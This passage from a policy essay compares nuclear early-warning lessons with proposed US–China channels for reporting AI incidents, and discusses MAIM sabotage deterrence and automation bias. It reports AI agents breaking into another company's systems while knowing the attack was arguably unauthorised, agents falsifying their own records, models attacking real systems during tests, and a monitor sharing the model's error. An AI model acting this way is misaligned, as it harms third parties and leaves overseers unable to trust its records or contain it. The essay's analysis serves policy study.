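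Under both sets of rules, the deadline runs from when a company learns of the incident. A developer could overlook a break-in for seven months, report it within days of finding it and still comply. California's emergency office may pass a report to the federal government but does not have to, so even a report filed on time might never reach the officials running a channel to Beijing.

China has also been preparing at home. Its 2025 National Emergency Response Plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to Elmgren and Koh, and Xi has named "technological loss of control" as a concern. Chinese officials would therefore have a category for an American warning, but listing these incidents does not oblige China to warn other countries about them.

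### Which events each arrangement would cover

The US-China channel itself cannot go in the table below, because the governments have not published its scope.

| Event | Elmgren and Koh's channel | Ruhl's hotline | EU rules | California law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by criminals or terrorists | Yes | Not discussed | If serious harm follows | If the harm is catastrophic |
| Theft of a model | Yes, if the thief is a third party | Not discussed | Yes, under the code | If someone is killed or injured |
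| Attack by a state | No, once attributed | Not discussed | If serious harm follows | If the harm is catastrophic |
| Malfunction | Yes, if civilian and urgent | Yes, including military systems | If serious harm follows | If the harm is catastrophic |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | If serious harm follows | If someone is injured, or possibly if the model deceives its developer |

The proposed channels cover malfunction and loss of control best. The two governments' interests also overlap most there, because a runaway system could harm both countries without either having intended it. Misuse by terrorists comes next. Theft is harder, since the United States already accuses Chinese firms of copying its models. A channel for reporting thefts by third parties would be of little use to an American official who suspected China.

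State attacks have the weakest coverage, and some of that gap is unavoidable. The channel could still help when a government wrongly suspects such an attack, which is presumably part of what Bessent meant by preventing a misunderstanding. To do this, it would need people on duty who could find out within hours what a company's models had been doing. After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI took about a day to link its agents to the Hugging Face incident, even though it had its own staff and records and the victim cooperated.

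## Which lessons of nuclear warning apply to AI, and where does the comparison fail?

In November 1979, NORAD's officers took less than six minutes to establish that the Soviet attack on their screens was false. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had been attacking another company for more than a week before anyone at OpenAI connected them with the break-in. The officers had an easier problem because a missile launch leaves physical evidence, which people who doubted the computer could look for. AI agents that break into a computer leave only digital records, which can look much like the traces of criminals or spies and which the agents may be able to alter.

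Lessons about how organisations behave therefore carry over to AI better than lessons that depend on the physics of missiles.

### Keeping tests away from the real world

NORAD tested attack-simulation software on its live warning computers, and built a separate test centre only after a simulated attack had appeared on its live screens. AI developers also need to isolate their tests, but they have to contain a model's real actions rather than false data. Claude models, for example, broke into real organisations' systems while attempting exercises that their testers had described as fictional.

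OpenAI's agents looked for a way out, which NORAD's simulation could not do. Telling a model that its surroundings are imaginary is a poor safeguard and may make things worse, because a model that treats everything as imaginary has less reason to hold back when it reaches a real system. Unplugging the network cable works whether or not the model accepts what it is told. Some tests need internet access, as the British government's did. For those, the best substitute is probably a person who watches the traffic and can cut it off.

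### Finding a second witness

The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 ended quickly because satellites and radars gave officers evidence that had not passed through the faulty computers. Independent evidence matters for AI too, but it is harder to find. Most of the evidence about a misbehaving model is in its developer's records, and METR found that some of OpenAI's agents had falsified their own records.

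A second AI system does not necessarily catch the first one's mistakes. Anthropic's monitoring program read a Claude model's reasoning and repeated the model's mistake of treating a real attack as simulated. As with the shared computer, a second check adds little if the same error can affect both checks.

The best independent evidence in July came from the victim, Hugging Face, which had its own records of the intrusion. The two companies worked out what had happened by comparing what each knew. Network and cloud companies may also hold records that an agent cannot reach. Developers could create another source by sending a record of each agent's actions to a computer that the agent cannot write to.

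### What can wait and what cannot

During a nuclear alarm, waiting was usually the safest choice for a president whose forces could survive an attack. In an AI incident, whether waiting is safest depends on which action people are delaying. On 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping the test that led to the break-in. Stopping it would have wasted some time and computing power, but they could have restarted it the next day.

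SAC could send up its bombers on weak evidence because it could call them back, which it could not do with missiles. In an AI crisis, people can likewise pause a model, disconnect a network or warn a possible victim early, and reverse the step later. Retaliating against another country is more like launching a missile, and needs much better evidence.

Waiting can also do more harm in an AI incident than it did in a nuclear false alarm, which resolved itself within about half an hour because any real missiles would have arrived by then. An AI incident may have no such end. Software that copies itself, or a stolen model in the hands of criminals, could keep doing harm while diplomats discuss who was responsible. RAND analysts warned in July 2026 that AI incidents might spread through infrastructure and supply chains, and argued that the ability to recover could become decisive. Retaliation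 would not stop the spread, so governments have a reason to separate the urgent work of containing the harm from the slower process of deciding who caused it.

### Talking regularly and admitting mistakes

The American and Soviet navies kept holding annual meetings under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement even when relations were very bad, while leaders often left emergency lines unanswered. The idea of copying the agreement has supporters in both the United States and China. Ruhl notes that the US National Security Commission on AI proposed an agreement modelled on it for incidents involving autonomous systems, and that Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, has praised the 1972 agreement as a way to manage the rivalry.

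Such meetings would have plenty of AI incidents to discuss, because small ones are common. But two naval officers discussing a near-collision had both seen the ships, whereas one side in an AI incident may know only that something entered its network. The company that can explain what happened may not want competitors to learn how its model failed.

Admitting errors promptly matters even more for AI than it did for missiles. Pakistan at least knew that the missile of March 2022 had come from India. A Chinese ministry that found an AI agent in its computers might have no idea where it came from, and the developer might be the only one able to explain it. But a duty to report can't help until the developer notices the incident, and Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its own. Elmgren and Koh accept that poor knowledge at home could make a channel confusing, but they would set one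 up anyway, because negotiating it will take time and the risks are growing quickly. This seems right as long as nobody treats a lack of messages as evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

### Alarms in a crisis

Like nuclear alarms, AI incidents are most dangerous in a crisis, when people already half expect an attack. An unexplained intrusion into a Chinese port's computers would alarm Beijing much more during a confrontation over Taiwan than in an ordinary week.

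However, AI differs from nuclear weapons even outside a crisis. No country had ever fired nuclear missiles at another, and Stanislav Petrov could start by assuming that a surprise missile attack was very unlikely. Someone who finds an intruder in a government network cannot assume that it is harmless, because spies and criminals break into such networks all the time, so an innocent explanation is harder to believe even when it is true. But a government that suspects an intrusion rarely has to respond within minutes, and a mistaken response would normally do far less damage than a nuclear launch.

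### Who acted, and on whose orders?

Everyone who handled a nuclear alarm in the United States worked for the government or its military, so a president could say with some confidence whether the country had launched a missile. A president can't be as sure what every AI agent run by an American company has done. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate over deterrence and superintelligence, treats each country as a single decision-maker for simplicity, but notes that independent companies make many of the key decisions in the United States. A foreign government may not believe that Washington knows so little about what these companies' AI agents are doing.

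Misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, raise a further problem because, unlike a faulty chip, they can look for ways around an obstacle. The 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow covered accidental and unauthorised incidents, and what happened at OpenAI was closer to an unauthorised one. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote that their attack was arguably unauthorised but carried on, which is more like an officer disobeying orders than an equipment failure.

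But a government can arrest and question a single disobedient officer, whereas a model may be running in thousands of copies. If one copy misbehaves in a certain situation, the others may well do the same. A useful warning would therefore have to include whether the model is still running, who else has a copy and what seems to trigger the behaviour. Nuclear accident reports never needed these details, because removing a bad chip at NORAD left no copies of the fault running in other people's computers.

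### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is the best-known attempt to build an AI strategy on the nuclear model, and it deals with deliberate attempts at domination as well as accidents. The paper uses "superintelligence" in its usual sense of AI that is far better than people at nearly every mental task. Its idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is named after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked.

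They expect that a country with sole control of a superintelligence could quickly develop weapons that its rivals could not resist, perhaps even a way to disable their nuclear forces. The rivals would also be in danger if the country lost control of the system, so either way they would have a strong reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, adds that sabotage is feasible because advanced AI depends on huge data centres that are hard to put underground, on fragile supplies of chips and on companies with lax security. A government that expects rivals to sabotage its project should see less point in racing.

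The sabotage would begin with small, covert interference and could escalate to open cyberattacks and then physical strikes on data centres. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. To make mistakes less likely, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to discuss these steps in advance and find ways to distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that serves ordinary customers.

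Despite its name, MAIM differs greatly from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a government practising MAIM would act before its rival had attacked anyone. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that the proposal "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and compare MAIM to American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme.

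A formal model helps to explain why they did not simply copy nuclear deterrence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates how large a prize would make a nuclear first strike worthwhile. Let π be the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of making the attempt. The smallest prize that would justify a strike is:

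**V\* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π**

Suppose D is 100 and I is 1. If the strike has a 90 per cent chance of success, a prize worth about 12 is enough to justify it. If the enemy protects its forces and the strike's chance of success falls to 10 per cent, the prize has to be worth 910. A reliable second strike therefore makes waiting much more attractive, and the more destructive the war would be, the stronger the effect.

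In the same paper's model of a race to artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking), even a catastrophic D gives neither side a reason to stop. Nobody can retaliate against a rival that has already won, and a government that holds back does not make a disaster any less likely, because its rival carries on. This result depends on the rival carrying on regardless, which MAIM is meant to change by penalizing the race itself.

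### What if the signals are wrong?

To threaten sabotage, a government has to know when its rival is getting close to superintelligence, and it could easily be wrong. Jason Ross Arnold describes a hypothetical case in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). American intelligence sees China stockpiling advanced chips and wrongly concludes that it is close to superintelligence, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. The United States sabotages the project and China retaliates. Arnold worries equally about missing a real breakthrough. Intelligence agencies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may leave no visible sign. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had needed much less computing power than they expected.

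Each government might also fear that the other was about to sabotage it, and decide to go first. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that AI development has no line as unmistakable as a nuclear attack. A country could add a little computing power each month and never give its rival an obvious moment to act.

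Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They argue that governments will spy on each other's AI projects and prepare to disrupt them anyway, so it would be safer to agree on what each step means. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact red line. The United States has never said precisely which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no one has tested the threshold. They say a recursion takes months or years in most projections, which would leave time for a small act of sabotage to serve as a warning.

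MAIM's supporters are right that the temptation to sabotage would exist without their proposal. But American officials learned from launch on warning that preparing an option also makes it easier to use by mistake. A government with sabotage plans ready and a doctrine of acting before it is too late is more likely to act on a bad report than one that has to improvise. MAIM's supporters also believe that waiting through a real breakthrough would be nearly as bad as losing a war. Under the launch rule, leaders who agree with them will act on weaker evidence.

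The proposal does have one advantage over launch on warning, because people can repair the damage from a mistaken cyberattack on a training run. That advantage depends on AI projects staying easy to sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja accordingly advise against protecting AI projects in ways that a rival might see as a drastic escalation, but weak security also helps thieves and terrorists.

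Some RAND researchers would rather make AI systems and society harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) takes the word "rideout" from nuclear planning, where it means absorbing an attack. Mazarr's version of the approach includes a formal promise not to attack the other side's AI projects, better intelligence about those projects, and dispersed, well-protected data centres. The approach resembles Albert Wohlstetter's 1958 argument that a country able to survive an attack has time to check whether a warning is real.

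The disagreement is about how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small steps, with much faster progress in some fields than in others, so that no single moment would give one country control over the rest. If so, it is sensible to rely on resilience while a rival is ahead. But if recursive self-improvement could turn a small lead into a permanent one, resilience might only delay defeat. Mazarr concedes that a single, profound threshold could change his conclusion.

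Delaney estimates a roughly 25 per cent chance that events will follow the MAIM pattern. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence, a 60 per cent chance that it would then sabotage American development enough to delay it by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that Washington would back down. These are personal judgements. Mazarr would probably put the 70 per cent estimate lower, since most reports he has seen suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition.

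### Attacks that look like accidents

Hendrycks and colleagues note that covert sabotage could pass for an ordinary training failure. This complicates any channel for reporting AI accidents, because under MAIM a government reporting a malfunction in good faith might be describing an attack, possibly to the attacker.

A government could also attack with AI agents and report the result as a malfunction. The excuse "our model did it without being told" would have been ridiculous a few years ago, but it is plausible after 2026 because several American companies have truthfully said much the same. Officials who had trained only for accidents might believe it and hold back their defences while the attack continued. Officers in Hawaii made a similar mistake in 1941, when they decided that the aircraft on the radar were friendly.

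Elmgren and Koh suggest leaving state attacks out of the channel. This keeps arguments about blame out of it but doesn't solve this problem. At the start of an incident, nobody can reliably tell accidents from attacks. Criminals may also have stolen the model. The government receiving the warning then has no enemy state to blame and needs help quickly. In 2023, the Institute for Security and Technology described how UN negotiators were setting up contacts for a similar case, a cyberattack that seems to come from the territory of a distant country with which the victim has no regular security line.

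One channel could serve for both accidents and attacks if its messages contained facts that were useful whatever the cause. Suppose an American official reports that a model has escaped from a test. The message could list the network addresses the model is using, the software it has installed and how to remove it. An honest government would lose little by sending this. A government hiding an attack would have to give up its own operation or send false details that the victim could soon catch. Such a message therefore tests honesty better than a reassurance the recipient can't check, such as the one General Mark Milley allegedly gave his Chinese counterpart in 2020, according to Ruhl: "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time".

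Accepting a report should not commit the recipient to believing its explanation. Officials could confirm receipt, use the technical details and keep investigating. The two sides could then review the year's incidents together, as the navies did. A single reported malfunction in a naval shipyard's network proves very little, but if all the malfunctions a country reports occur in its rival's shipyards, accident would be an unlikely explanation. Accusations and threats would still belong on the leaders' hotline, so that a political quarrel did not shut down the technical channel.

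A patient attacker could exploit this arrangement by making a few genuine reports to build trust, or by disclosing an operation that had already served its purpose. The channel can make a false excuse harder to pass off, but it can't replace defences that work whether or not the excuse is true.

### Would a machine have doubted the alarm?

FAS (2025) reports that workshop participants broadly agreed AI was already part of nuclear early warning and signal processing. They worried more about AI results meant to support a rapid decision than about results people could check without time pressure.

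Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests that faster analysis by AI might give leaders more time, though it might also produce new false alarms. A program trained to recognize sunlight on high clouds might have rejected the five "missiles" of September 1983 before any siren sounded. But that alarm came from an unusual alignment of satellite, clouds and Sun, and machine learning is least reliable on cases unlike its training data. There are also no sensor recordings of a real nuclear missile attack, because there has never been one, so a warning program would have to learn from simulations, which might repeat the mistakes of the planners who wrote them.

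Any time saved might also be lost. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) warns that a country afraid of falling behind in AI might adopt launch on warning to protect its deterrent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would shorten the time for decisions in a crisis, and cites the Soviet "dead hand" as a precedent for leaving those decisions to machines. But Soviet officials apparently chose not to use the fully automatic system they had designed, which weakens the precedent. The paper acknowledges that machines might decide more rationally than frightened leaders, but it also cites the strategist Kenneth Payne, who doubts that programs built on pattern recognition can understand context and meaning. He thinks an AI that assumed perfectly rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis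 that American and Soviet officials avoided.

Petrov could check the computer's alarm against the satellite's picture, and he already distrusted the system. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) treats his decision as disobedience and asks whether a military AI could allow for it. But his superiors apparently already had the alarm, and the informed second opinion he added is probably what should be preserved, rather than the disobedience. To give one, an officer needs access to the original data and permission to say that the computer is wrong.

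His distrust of the system would be harder to keep. Relying too much on a machine's advice is known as automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a review which found that people make more such errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A better warning system could therefore make officers worse at catching its mistakes. It might still be safer overall, although any false alarm that got through would come from a machine that everyone had good reason to trust. For example, if an old system raises ten false alarms and officers catch nine, one gets through. If a new system raises only one and officers have a 50% chance of catching it, an average of half a false alarm gets through.

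Training may reduce automation bias. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify a military target, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answers. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 comparable members of the public in nine countries. But the cadets were volunteers answering a survey that took about twelve minutes, and they faced no consequences for a wrong answer.

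People are sometimes wrong to overrule a computer. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the result. Petrov also overruled a computer, but he chose to wait, whereas the crew fired. A sensible rule would therefore make it easy for a person to use their own judgement to stop an attack, but hard to start one against the machine's advice.

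Governments have so far promised something less specific. Russia told the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces, and China made a similar commitment in a November 2025 white paper, according to the Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations*. In July 2026 the association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* called keeping a human in the loop necessary but "woefully insufficient". A president who makes the final decision based on a machine's summary satisfies the promise, even if nobody has looked at the satellite data.

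Petrov's crew could check one image, but investigators of an AI incident may have nothing comparable. METR's investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents they considered unreliable. Investigators can still choose a sample of the original records and read it themselves before they tell a government whose model was responsible.
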